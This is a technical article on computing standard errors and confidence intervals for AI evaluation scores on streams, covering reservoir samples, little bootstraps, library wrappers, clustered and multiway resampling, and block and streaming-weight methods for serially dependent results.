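Early results are more likely to be stored but have more chances of being overwritten, and the two effects cancel. Result j is stored with probability k/j and, if stored, overwrites any given earlier result in the sample with probability 1/k, so that earlier result survives with probability 1 − (k/j) × (1/k) = (j − 1)/j. Multiplying these probabilities for j from i + 1 to N gives i/N. Since result i was stored with probability k/i, the probability that it is still stored after N results is (k/i) × (i/N) = k/N for every i.

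An evaluator can run the ordinary bootstrap on the k stored results. This gives the standard error of a score on k items, so the evaluator multiplies it by √(k/N) to get the standard error of the overall score, which comes from running totals over all N. For example, if the reservoir holds 1,000 of 100,000 results and its bootstrap standard error is 0.0142, the standard error of the overall score is 0.0142 × √0.01 = 0.0014. If the evaluator computes the estimate from the reservoir, as with an exact median, the estimate is only as precise as k results allow, so the bootstrap standard error applies without rescaling.

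*Subsampling* and the *m out of n bootstrap* are two older methods that compute a statistic on many small samples. *Statistical Methods and Computing for Big Data* (2015) explains that they need the same correction. The correction assumes that the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, which is true for means and ratios, and usually for medians, but not for a maximum.

Because the reservoir holds actual results, evaluators can compute any statistic from it, including one they think of after the stream has ended. For a score near 0.72, 1,000 stored results also give a steadier standard error than 20 groups, typically accurate to within about 2%. But the reservoir can easily miss rare failures. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, a reservoir of 1,000 contains no harmful response about 90% of the time, and the bootstrap then gives a standard error of zero.

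### The bag of little bootstraps

Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues (2011), in *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data*, proposed a method that also works on small samples but needs no rescaling. They had in mind statistics that are expensive to compute, such as the coefficients of a regression with thousands of variables. An ordinary resample contains about 63% of the distinct data points, so each replicate costs nearly as much as the original estimate. The bag of little bootstraps works as follows:

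1. Draw s small subsets of m results each.
2. For each result in a subset, draw a count, as if N picks were spread at random over the m results.
3. Compute the statistic on the subset with these counts as weights. Repeat steps 2 and 3 r times.
4. Take the standard error or the percentiles of the r replicates, and average them over the s subsets.

The counts in each replicate sum to the full sample size N, not the subset size m. For a proportion, the variance of the replicates is therefore p(1 − p)/N, where p is the subset's score. This is the variance for the full sample, so it needs no rescaling. The computer handles only m distinct results at a time. In the paper's example, a million data points of one megabyte each take up a terabyte, and an ordinary resample takes up about 632 gigabytes. With m set to N^0.6, a subset has 3,981 points and takes up about 4 gigabytes.

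In simulations with 20,000 data points, Kleiner and colleagues compared the widths of the intervals with the true widths. For linear regression, the bag of little bootstraps became accurate faster than the ordinary bootstrap at every subset size from N^0.5 to N^0.9. The m out of n bootstrap never became accurate with samples below N^0.7, or about 1,000 points. In the hardest case, a logistic regression, the bag of little bootstraps also gave larger errors with the smallest subsets. Kleiner and colleagues suggest N^0.7 as a reasonable subset size. They used 100 replicates per subset, and between one and 20 subsets were enough, though more were needed when the subsets were small. They did not measure coverage because that would have taken too many runs.

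They also tested both methods on 150 gigabytes of simulated data, using a cluster with 60 gigabytes of memory. The bag of little bootstraps gave an accurate answer before the ordinary bootstrap had finished one resample. This was a single run, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kleiner and colleagues note that a single pass is enough to draw the subsets. On a stream of unknown length, however, the program can't set m to N^0.7, so it has to fix m beforehand and keep each subset as a reservoir. It can draw the counts at the end, when N is known.

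Most AI evaluations would gain little from subsampling. It saves storage only if the subsets are much smaller than the whole data set (*Optimal Subsampling Bootstrap for Massive Data*, 2023). For a benchmark of 1,000 items, a subset of size N^0.7 has 126 items, so ten subsets would take more space than the benchmark's own results.

Small subsets also cause errors. Each result in a subset of 3,981 from a million counts about 251 times in an average replicate, so an extreme value has far too much influence. *Robust, scalable and fast bootstrap method for analyzing large scale data* (2015) shows that one outlying data point can ruin the results for least-squares regression. Response times and costs have such outliers, unlike scores between 0 and 1. Small subsets can also miss rare failures. If a million items include ten failures, there is about a two-in-three chance that ten subsets of 3,981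 contain none of them, which makes the estimated standard error zero.

### TorchMetrics: copies of a metric

TorchMetrics, a library of evaluation metrics for PyTorch models, has a BootStrapper class that can wrap any of its metrics. According to Lightning AI's documentation page *Bootstrapper*, the class keeps several copies of the metric in memory and resamples each incoming batch for each copy. By default it resamples with Poisson counts, which makes it the Poisson bootstrap with the metric's own totals in place of T and W.

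The default number of copies is 10. With so few, the standard error is typically off by more than 20%, and a percentile interval needs far more copies. An evaluator can set the number to 1,000. This takes little memory for accuracy, because each copy consists of a few numbers, but it could be a problem for a metric that has to store every prediction.

The wrapper's other option, multinomial sampling, draws an ordinary resample from each batch separately. The documentation describes this as an approximation to bootstrapping the whole data set. The approximation can be poor, because a batch of 50 items always contributes 50 draws. In an ordinary bootstrap, an easy batch and a hard batch of that size might contribute 60 and 40 draws in one replicate, then 40 and 60 in the next. Within-batch sampling removes this variation, so only differences between items in the same batch contribute to the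 standard error.

At batch size 1 there are no such differences. The only item gets drawn once for every copy, all copies stay identical, and the standard deviation is zero whatever the scores are. If items arrive in random order in batches of size m, the standard error is too small by a factor of about √((m − 1)/m):

| Batch size | Estimated standard error, as a share of the correct one |
|---|---|
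| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 32 | 98% |

Sorted items make the underestimate worse. If a model scores 0.94 on five batches of 100 questions and 0.50 on another five, its overall score is 0.72, but the within-batch standard error is 0.0124 instead of 0.0142, even though the batches are large. The smaller figure would be right only if every repetition of the evaluation had the same mix of easy and hard batches. Poisson counts don't depend on how the items are batched, so there is no good reason to switch from the default on a stream.

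The wrapper also returns the mean of the copies' values, which is easy to mistake for the score. In the documentation's example, 20 copies of an accuracy metric on 20 random answers give a mean of 0.2089. Accuracy on 20 answers must be a multiple of 0.05, so 0.2089 can't be the score. Evaluators can get the actual score by computing it separately with an unwrapped metric.

### TensorFlow Model Analysis: from the bootstrap to the jackknife

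TensorFlow Model Analysis, a library for evaluating machine-learning models, originally used the Poisson bootstrap by default but later switched to the jackknife. According to the release notes, as reproduced by PyUp, the change should cut running time and processor use by up to a factor of ten. The notes include no measurements, but a large saving is plausible because the jackknife updates one group per item instead of every replicate.

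The reproduced entry has no date or version number, but it probably belongs to version 0.23, since it requires version 0.23 of a companion library, tfx-bsl. The two libraries' version numbers also match in the package listings for versions just before and after it, Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-model-analysis : 0.22.1* and Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-model-analysis : 0.24.1*.

The same release cut the number of groups, which the library calls partitions, from 100 to 20. The developers acknowledged that this would make the intervals worse, but they wanted intervals for slices with fewer examples. A slice is a part of the data, such as all prompts in one language. If 200 examples fall at random into 100 partitions, about 13 partitions are empty, but with 20 partitions an empty one is very unlikely.

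Using 20 partitions raises the typical error in the standard error from 7% to 16%. For 720 correct answers in 1,000, the interval should extend 2.8 percentage points either side of the score, but it could easily come out at 2.3 or 3.2. The noise also lowers the coverage to about 93.5%, unless the evaluator replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.09, from the t distribution.

Using 20 partitions may be attractive for metrics that need far more memory than accuracy does. One such metric is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a model's scores separate positive from negative examples. TensorFlow's *TFMA Metrics* gives 10,000 thresholds as the default for approximating it. If a program keeps two eight-byte counts per threshold, 20 copies take up 3.2 megabytes per slice and 1,000 copies take up 160 megabytes.

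The release also changed the central value that the library reports from the average of the resamples to the metric on the actual data. This corrected a mistake that is easy to make with the TorchMetrics wrapper. The Poisson bootstrap remained available, and TensorFlow's reference page for *tfma.ConfidenceIntervalOptions*, last updated in April 2024, lists both methods. For an evaluation of a few thousand items, the bootstrap is still usually the better choice.

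### Memory, uses and failures compared

The memory figures below are for a mean or a ratio on a stream of a million items.

| Method | Memory per metric | Suitable statistics | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson bootstrap, 1,000 replicates | 2,000 numbers | Any that accept weights | Slow on very large streams |
| Streaming buckets, 20 buckets | 40 numbers | Means, and ratios if every bucket is large | Small or empty buckets |
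| Delete-a-group jackknife, 20 groups | 40 numbers | Means, ratios and other smooth statistics | Noisy standard error, no percentile interval |
| Reservoir sample, k = 1,000 | 1,000 results | Any with a known rate of convergence | Misses rare failures |
| Bag of little bootstraps, 10 subsets of 3,981 | 39,810 results | Expensive ones that accept weights | Outliers and rare failures |

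## Items that share a source (2012 to 2024)

All the methods so far treat each item as a separate draw from the population, which is often wrong. In a reading-comprehension test, several questions concern the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Multilingual benchmarks include the same question in several languages, and evaluators often put the same question to a model several times. Results that share a source form a cluster. They tend to be similar, so another result from the same source adds less information than one from a new source.

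### The design effect

Suppose that every cluster contains m results, each with variance σ², and that any two results in the same cluster have a correlation of r. The variance of a cluster's total score is then the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)r)

If the results were independent, the variance of their sum would be mσ². The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect. Clusters are independent of each other, so the variance of the overall mean increases by the same factor and the standard error by its square root.

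If the 1,000 questions in the earlier example, 720 of them answered correctly, concerned 100 passages with ten questions each, and r were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard error would rise from 0.0142 to 0.0273, and the 95% interval would widen from 0.692–0.748 to 0.666–0.774. The 1,000 questions would carry as much information as 270 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the passages would report a 95% interval whose actual coverage was about 69%.

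If r is 0, grouping questions by passage doesn't affect the standard error. If r is 1, the model gets either every question on a passage right or none, and the 1,000 questions give only as much information as 100 independent ones. A small correlation also matters when each passage has many questions. With 100 questions per passage, an r of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 6.

When clusters differ in size, using the average size for m understates the design effect. The right value is Σm²/Σm, the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen result. If 50 passages have one question each and 50 have 19 each, the average passage still has ten questions, but this value is 18.1 and the design effect is 6.1.

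A test designer therefore gains more from adding passages than from adding questions about existing ones. With 250 passages and two questions each, the standard error would be 0.0229, lower than 0.0273 even though the test has half as many questions.

All of this applies to estimating the score on a wider population of passages. For the score on these 1,000 questions alone, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. That randomness is usually independent across questions, unless the model answers all the questions on a passage in a single conversation.

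### Clustered standard errors

An evaluator doesn't need to know r. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences that works directly from the scores. If S is a cluster's total score, m its number of results, s̄ the overall mean and n the total number of results, then

SE = √(Σ(S − m × s̄)²) / n

where the sum runs over clusters. The quantity S − m × s̄ is the difference between a cluster's total and the total it would have at the average score. If the results in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations from the mean partly cancel. If they resemble each other, the deviations add up and the standard error grows.

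Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H consist of questions about passages of text, and MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The standard errors are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
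| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

Squaring the ratio gives the design effect, which is about 9.3 for DROP and 1.2 for RACE-H. DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but they carry only as much information as about 1,000 independent questions, compared with about 2,900 for RACE-H. DROP's clusters are larger, with an average of 16 questions compared with three, and the questions within each cluster also seem to be more alike. If all clusters in a benchmark were the same size, r would be about 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM.

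These differences are so large that borrowing a design effect from another benchmark, even one of the same type, would be risky. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading-comprehension tests in the Llama 3 report are probably too narrow.

### Repeated answers to one item

Several answers to the same question also form a cluster. Miller warns against treating each answer as if it came from a new question, because the standard error would be wrong no matter how many questions there were. He recommends averaging the scores for each question and applying the ordinary formula to the averages. If every question has the same number of answers, the clustered formula gives nearly the same result.

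Here r is the share of the variance that lies between questions. It was about 0.74 for the median model in the LeetCode data of Zhou and colleagues, where each model attempted every problem five times with a given prompt. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4, so five attempts at one problem give about as much information as 1.3 attempts at different problems.

Repeated answers still help somewhat. With K answers per question, the variance of the mean is

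(variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

where n is the number of questions. Miller gives an example in which the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Compared with a single answer, two answers reduce the variance of the mean by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

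When the model answers with a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can get the full reduction in variance at once by using the model's probability for the correct token as the score. Miller advises against trying to reduce variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. In the same example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero would make the model always right on half the questions and always wrong on the others. The variance between questions would triple to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, but repeated answers could not reduce it.

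Clusters can also be nested, for example when a model answers each of ten questions about a passage five times. Grouping by passage is then enough, because all 50 answers belong to the same passage.

### Running sums for clusters

The clustered formula contains the overall mean, which changes with every new result. Expanding the square solves this problem:

Σ(S − m × s̄)² = ΣS² − 2s̄ × ΣSm + s̄² × Σm²

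The sums on the right don't contain s̄, so a program can accumulate them as results arrive and insert the mean at the end. This is the delta method for a ratio, with the cluster's total score as the numerator and its size as the denominator.

If clusters arrive whole, the program needs only the current cluster's S and m and five running sums. Here is an example with four passages:

| Passage | S | m | S² | S × m | m² |
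|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Sum | 8 | 12 | 26 | 30 | 40 |

The mean is 8/12, or 0.667. The expanded formula gives 26 − 2 × 0.667 × 30 + 0.667² × 40 = 3.78, and the standard error is √3.78/12 = 0.162. The ordinary formula for a proportion gives 0.136.

If questions from different passages arrive interleaved, the program has to store S and m for each cluster. When a score s arrives, the program uses its cluster's S and m to add 2Ss + s² to the first sum, S + ms + s to the second and 2m + 1 to the third, and then updates S and m. The standard error is available at any point in the stream. For the 588 passages in DROP, the program stores 1,176 of these values, fewer than the 2,000 numbers that a Poisson bootstrap with 1,000 replicates keeps. Records for a million clusters take up 24 megabytes,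 with eight bytes each for the identifier, S and m.

This contradicts Bakshy and Eckles (2013), who reject clustered standard errors in the Facebook paper *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data* because such methods "cannot be applied in a streaming fashion". Their claim is too strong for the mean of an AI evaluation. It is more reasonable for the data that they and Google had in mind, where keeping even one record per cluster can be a problem. At Google, for example, no single server has a user's complete record.

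Bakshy and Eckles also worked with data grouped by both user and item. The usual formula for such data adds the variance clustered by user to the variance clustered by item, then subtracts the variance clustered by user–item pair, so it needs totals for every pair. In their advertising data, 1% of the users account for 24 million pairs, so the records for all users would take up tens of gigabytes. Resampling doesn't need this storage, and it also works for some statistics that they say have no clustered formula available, such as a mean that leaves out the most extreme values.

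### One weight per cluster

To bootstrap clustered results, the program gives all results in a cluster the same random weight in each replicate. For example, one replicate might count all ten questions on one passage twice and leave out all ten on another. The replicate's mean score is ΣwS/Σwm. The variance of this mean across replicates is approximately Σ(S − m × s̄)²/n², the square of the clustered standard error.

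The difficulty on a stream is that a passage can reappear at any time, perhaps on another machine, and has to get the same weights again. Chamandy and colleagues and Bakshy and Eckles solve this by deriving the weights from the cluster's identifier:

1. Hash the identifier, such as "passage 12", to get a number, as in streaming buckets.
2. Use that number as the seed of a random number generator. The same seed always produces the same sequence.
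3. Draw B weights, one for each replicate.
4. Update the B weighted sums with the score and these weights, as in the ordinary Poisson bootstrap.

Any machine that receives a question on passage 12 draws the same weights, without storing them or communicating with other machines. Adding up the machines' weighted sums at the end is enough.

The method depends on the hash function giving the same result everywhere. Python's built-in hash normally gives different results for the same text each time the program starts, so two machines would give the same passage different weights. The identifiers also have to be unique. If two benchmarks both have a "passage 12", their unrelated questions will share weights unless the program adds the benchmark's name to the identifier. Chamandy and colleagues took a similar precaution by using one hash to assign users to treatment and control groups and an unrelated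 one for the weights.

Using the same identifiers for two models tested on the same items also gives the models matching weights, as a paired comparison requires.

### Prompts and judges: two groupings at once

A result can belong to two clusters, neither of which contains the other. Suppose a model responds to 200 prompts and 20 judges each score every response, giving 4,000 scores. Scores for the same prompt resemble each other because some prompts are harder than others, and so do scores from the same judge because some judges are stricter. Grouping the scores only by prompt or only by judge ignores the other source of similarity.

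A common model treats each score as the overall mean plus a prompt effect, a judge effect and a remainder. Suppose that these three parts have variances of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.09. The variance of the mean is then

0.10/200 + 0.01/20 + 0.09/4,000 ≈ 0.00102

and the standard error is 0.032. The judges contribute as much as the prompts, although they differ much less, because there are only 20 of them. More prompts would not reduce their part, so with these 20 judges the standard error can't fall below 0.022.

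In *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* (2000), Peter McCullagh showed that no bootstrap can get this variance exactly right in general. This holds for every scheme that redraws scores from the table by a random rule that doesn't depend on the scores. One scheme he examined resamples the table's rows and columns separately. Its variance estimate is close for most data, but three times too large if neither rows nor columns have any effect.

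Random weights help explain the factor of three. If each score's weight is the product of an independent prompt weight and judge weight, both with mean 1 and variance 1, then the product has mean 1 and an average square of 2 × 2 = 4. Its variance is therefore 3 instead of 1, so the remainder is counted three times.

For a complete table like this one, McCullagh gives an ordinary formula that has no such bias. It needs only the total for each row and column and the sum of all squared scores. For 200 prompts and 20 judges, that is 221 numbers, which a program can easily update as scores arrive. The estimate can be negative, but this is very unlikely in a large table.

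Most large data sets are far from complete. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied resampling by row and column for data such as Netflix's 100 million film ratings, where most viewers rated only a small fraction of the films. The average rating is one of about 56,200 for its film and one of about 646 by its viewer. An ordinary bootstrap treats all ratings as independent, so it understates the part of the variance that comes from films by a factor of about 56,200. Resampling rows and columns gives a variance that is usually only slightly too large, even if some films or viewers vary more than others.

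Owen also considered correcting the excess, which is about twice the variance from the ordinary bootstrap. One could run both methods and subtract the excess, but the resulting variance estimate might be negative, and he suggests a slightly wide interval may be preferable.

Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, adapted the method to streams. They draw an independent weight for each prompt and each judge, in the terms of the example, and multiply them. If a prompt has weight 2 and a judge has weight 3, that judge's score for that prompt has weight 6. The hash of each identifier supplies the seed, so one pass is enough. For the 200 prompts and 20 judges, the model above implies these average results:

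| Random weight | Standard error |
|---|---|
| One per score | 0.007 |
| One per prompt | 0.023 |
| One per judge | 0.022 |
| Prompt weight × judge weight | 0.033 |
| *Correct value* | *0.032* |

The method works for any number of groupings, but its largest possible error grows as groupings are added. With three groupings, the estimated variance can be up to about seven times too large if only the remainder varies. Owen and Eckles prove that the excess becomes negligible if the main groupings have real effects, no single prompt or judge dominates the data, and few results share more than one grouping.

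Owen and Eckles applied their method to 18 million Facebook comments, grouped by commenter, by the person who shared the link, and by link. American users wrote slightly longer comments than British users on the web and slightly shorter ones on phones. Both differences remained significant when the intervals accounted for all three groupings, but these intervals were much wider than those that accounted for commenters alone. Some people both commented and shared links, so Owen and Eckles used different parts of the hash for the two roles to keep the weights independent. The same precaution makes sense if one language model both writes some of the prompts and judges some of the responses.

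*Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that resampling each grouping separately is valid in large samples for means and smooth functions of means. In *Bootstrap with Cluster-Dependence in Two or More Dimensions*, Menzel proposes a bootstrap that adapts to the data and becomes accurate for any given population as the sample grows. He also proves that no method can guarantee accuracy for every population at a given sample size, however large. The product of weights is probably good enough for an evaluation, since its main fault is that it makes the interval somewhat too wide.

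### The experiments at Facebook

Bakshy and Eckles tested how much the choice of grouping matters in practice. They used click rates on Facebook's advertisements, search results and news feed, where each observation belongs to a user and an item. They used a hash to divide the users at random into 100 segments, then compared the segments in pairs. Ten such divisions gave 500 comparisons for each data set, with 500 bootstrap replicates each. All segments received the same treatment, so a correct 95% interval for the difference in click rates should exclude zero in about 5% of the comparisons.

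The intervals were far too narrow when each observation had an independent weight, and the error grew as the data covered more days and the same users and items kept returning. After two weeks of search data, nearly 50% of the intervals excluded zero. Using one weight per item also often gave intervals that were too narrow. Using one weight per user gave accurate intervals, while multiplying user and item weights made them somewhat too wide.

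In the advertising data, an observation shared its item with about 6,600 others in its segment, but its user with only about 18. Ignoring the items still did no harm, because both segments in a pair saw much the same items. A popular advertisement raised both click rates, so its effect cancelled out of the difference.

This cancellation is incomplete if a treatment works better for some items than for others. Bakshy and Eckles simulated such treatments, with an average effect of zero, on up to 3,000 users and 200 advertisements. They chose variances similar to those in their real data and ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. When the effect varied moderately between items, nominal 95% intervals from user weights contained the true average effect in 87.5% of simulations. Intervals from the product of weights remained slightly too wide, even when the effect varied greatly.

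Bakshy and Eckles also simulated groups that saw different items, but they later withdrew those simulations because of a software error. Their variance formula still implies that items contribute more to the variance in this case, because less of the item effects cancels out between groups.

In a single score, such as one model's attack success rate, the difficulty of the prompts and the strictness of the judges don't cancel out as they can in a comparison. The success of user weights at Facebook is therefore no reason to leave out a grouping. A comparison of two models on the same prompts with the same judges is closest to Facebook's case. Even there, some prompts may suit one model better, and the simulations suggest that ignoring this makes the interval too narrow.

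### When there are few clusters

The accuracy of a clustered standard error depends on the number of clusters, not on the number of results. McCullagh shows that resampling whole clusters of equal size gives a variance that is too small by a factor of (b − 1)/b, where b is the number of clusters. The clustered formula above has the same bias. The standard error is also noisy when b is small, and both problems reduce the coverage. For equal clusters with normally distributed means, the effects are:

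| Clusters | Standard error too small by | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval | Multiplier after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11% | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 5% | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 1% | 94% | 2.01 |

The correction multiplies the variance by b/(b − 1) and replaces 1.96 with the multiplier in the last column, which comes from the t distribution with b − 1 degrees of freedom. It is less reliable if the clusters are very unequal in size. If half of all questions concern one passage, the result depends mostly on that passage, however many others there are.

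Having few clusters is a particular problem when the clusters are judges, since many evaluations use only two or three. Owen and Eckles's approximation assumes that each judge accounts for a small share of the scores, which can't be true with so few. With three judges, Poisson weights also leave about 5% of the replicates empty, because all three judges get a weight of zero. Treating the judges as fixed, reporting each one's score separately, and using prompt weights for the interval is usually better. The interval then reflects uncertainty about how these judges would score other prompts, but not about how other judges would score them. Data from a single judge contain no information about how much judges differ.

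The choice of cluster can involve a compromise. Red-teaming prompts might come from 400 templates written by eight testers, each of whom may have a characteristic style. Grouping by tester accounts for that similarity but leaves only eight clusters, while grouping by template gives a steadier standard error that may be too small. If the two standard errors are similar, grouping by template is probably sufficient. If the standard error grouped by tester is much larger, the evaluation needs more testers, because more prompts from the same eight would hardly narrow the interval.

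## Results that depend on their order (1989 to 2026)

Clusters have clear boundaries because each question belongs to only one passage. Other results resemble each other only because they are close together in the order of arrival. Statisticians call this serial dependence. The resemblance fades gradually as results get further apart, so there is no obvious place to divide them into groups.

### When neighbouring results are alike

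Results from live traffic are likely to depend on their order. A news story can lead thousands of people to ask a deployed model about the same subject within an hour, and a model that handles that subject badly will fail repeatedly. Grouping the conversations by user doesn't remove this dependence, because the failures come from different users. An agent that keeps notes between tasks might record a wrong assumption in one task and rely on it in the next ten. In red-teaming, testers who find a wording that works usually try variations of it, so successes tend to come in runs.

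In a fixed benchmark, by contrast, the order of the questions has no effect on the answers if the program sends each question in a separate call with no shared memory. Neighbouring scores may still be correlated if the file lists the questions by subject, with easy geography questions followed by hard chemistry questions. Shuffling the questions before the evaluation removes this correlation and makes early results more representative of the whole benchmark.

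Shuffling the tasks doesn't always make the results independent. Questions about the same passage remain a cluster wherever they appear, and an agent with memory carries its notes from task to task in any order. Shuffling the scores after the run helps even less, because the ordinary standard error is the same for every order.

If the memory is reset from time to time, clustering is the simplest solution. For example, if an agent completes 50 sessions of 20 tasks and starts each session with empty notes, each session is a cluster, and the clustered standard error allows for any pattern of dependence within it. The same applies to separate red-teaming conversations, if the testers don't carry ideas from one to the next. The methods below are for streams with no such breaks, or too few.

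### What it costs to ignore the order

Suppose that each of n results has variance σ² and that results k places apart have a correlation of r_k. If n is large, the variance of their mean is approximately

(σ²/n) × (1 + 2(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …))

The 2 is there because each result has neighbours on both sides. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) gives the same quantity as a sum of covariances over all distances.

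If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5 and halves with each further step, the correlations are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. They add up to 1, so the variance triples. For 720 successes in 1,000 results, the standard error rises from 0.0142 to 0.0246 and the 95% interval widens from 0.692–0.748 to 0.672–0.768. Other correlations that decay geometrically have these effects:

| Correlation between neighbours | Variance multiplied by | Independent results worth as much as 1,000 | Coverage of an ordinary 95% interval |
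|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 667 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 333 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 111 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 19 | 53 | 35% |

Checking only the correlation between neighbouring results can be misleading. A correlation of 0.05 between results up to 20 places apart triples the variance of the mean. With 1,000 results, an estimated correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so none of those 20 correlations would be distinguishable from chance.

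Serial dependence can also make an ordinary interval too wide. If testers move to a harder target after every success, the next result is more likely to be a failure. The correlation between successive results is then negative, so the mean varies less than the ordinary formula implies.

### Resampling blocks

The ordinary bootstrap draws results one at a time, which destroys any correlation between neighbours. Künsch (1989), in *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations*, proposed drawing blocks of consecutive results instead:

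1. Choose a block length ℓ.
2. Pick a random starting point and copy the ℓ results that begin there.
3. Repeat the second step until the copy has n results, then compute the statistic.

Blocks may overlap, and the same block may appear more than once. For example, with six results and blocks of two, the starting points 2, 2 and 5 give results 2, 3, 2, 3, 5 and 6.

The block bootstrap loses correlations between results in different blocks. In effect, for blocks of length ℓ, it multiplies the correlation at distance k by 1 − k/ℓ and ignores correlations at distance ℓ or more. If the true variance factor is 3, as in the example above, blocks of ten give about 2.6 on average, which makes the standard error about 7% too small. Blocks of 50 reduce this shortfall to about 1%. But 1,000 results contain only 20 separate blocks of that length, so the random error in the standard error rises from about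 6% to about 13%.

Künsch showed that the block length has to grow with the number of results, n, but more slowly. The best length is proportional to n^(1/3), according to Bühlmann. With a constant of 1, this means blocks of 10 for 1,000 results and 100 for a million. The best constant depends on how correlated the results are, which an evaluator rarely knows in advance. For the mean of 1,000 results, the best length is about 14 if neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.5 and about 51 if the correlation is 0.9. Bühlmann wrote in 2002 that the block length had no practically relevant interpretation and that diagnostic tools for it were undeveloped, although methods for estimating the best length from the data already existed.

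### Correlated weights

Like Efron's bootstrap, the block bootstrap can be written with counts. In the example with six results, the counts are 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1. Neighbours often have the same count because they tend to be in the same blocks.

Bühlmann's 1993 doctoral thesis replaced the counts with a wider class of correlated random weights. Bücher and Kojadinovic (2014) describe the requirements in *Dependent multiplier bootstraps for non-degenerate U-statistics under mixing conditions with applications*. Once centred on 1, the weights must have a variance of 1 and be independent of the data. The correlation between two weights must depend only on the distance between their results and be zero beyond distance ℓ. The block bootstrap is almost a special case, in which the correlation falls linearly from 1 to 0 with distance.

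The reason for the correlation is visible in the variance of the replicates. If c(i − j) is the correlation between the weights of results i and j, this variance is approximately

(1/n²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ c(i − j) × (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

If the weights are independent, c is zero unless i = j, and the formula reduces to the ordinary variance. If all weights in a replicate were equal, c would always be 1. The double sum would then be the square of Σ(sᵢ − s̄), which is zero, so the standard error would be zero too. The weights should therefore be nearly equal over distances at which the scores are correlated, and nearly independent over much longer distances.

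A smooth curve that starts out flat causes less bias than a straight line, which noticeably reduces the correlation even between close neighbours. With such a curve and the best choice of ℓ, the mean squared error of the variance estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/5), as Bücher and Kojadinovic report, compared with n^(−2/3) for the block bootstrap. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 5.7 times as many results with smooth weights and eight times as many with blocks.

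Neither method suits a stream, because ℓ has to grow. If ℓ is the whole-number part of n^(1/3), it rises from 10 to 11 at the 1,331st result. By then, the program has already used weights with the correlations for ℓ = 10 to add the first 1,330 results to every replicate's running sums. It can't correct those sums, so it has to draw new weights for the whole stream and apply them to the old scores, which it must have kept.

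### Weights whose memory grows

Palm and Nagler avoid this by letting the correlation increase along the stream. Early weights keep the short memory that they had when the program drew them, and later weights have a longer one. For each replicate, the weight of result i is

wᵢ = 1 + ρᵢ(wᵢ₋₁ − 1) + √(1 − ρᵢ²) × ζᵢ, with ρᵢ = 1 − i^(−β)

Here ζᵢ is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution, and β is a constant between 0 and 0.5. The new weight is 1 plus a share ρᵢ of the previous weight's difference from 1, plus noise. The factor in front of the noise keeps the variance at 1, since ρᵢ² + (1 − ρᵢ²) = 1. For the first result ρ is 0, so the starting value of w doesn't matter.

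When a score s arrives, the program does the following for each replicate:

1. Draw ζ and compute the new weight w from the previous one.
2. Add w × s to T and w to W, as in the Poisson bootstrap.
3. Keep w for the next result and discard s.

Each result takes the same amount of work to process, however many came before it. The program stores three numbers per replicate, one more than the Poisson bootstrap, so 1,000 replicates take 24 kilobytes.

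With β = 0.414, the value that Palm and Nagler recommend, ρ at the 1,000th result is 1 − 1,000^(−0.414), or about 0.943. If the previous weight was 1.8 and ζ is −0.5, the new weight is 1 + 0.943 × 0.8 − 0.333 × 0.5, or about 1.59. The correlation between two weights falls to roughly a third over i^β places, which can serve as a measure of the weights' memory:

| Result | ρ | Memory, in results |
|---|---|---|
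| 100 | 0.852 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.943 | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.978 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.997 | 306 |

A larger β gives a longer memory, which captures more of the dependence but makes the variance estimate noisier. In the bounds that Palm and Nagler prove, the squared bias shrinks as n^(−2β/(1 + β)) and the variance of the estimate as n^(β − 1). The total error bound shrinks at the slower of these two rates, so the best β makes the exponents equal. Setting them equal gives β² + 2β − 1 = 0, so β = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

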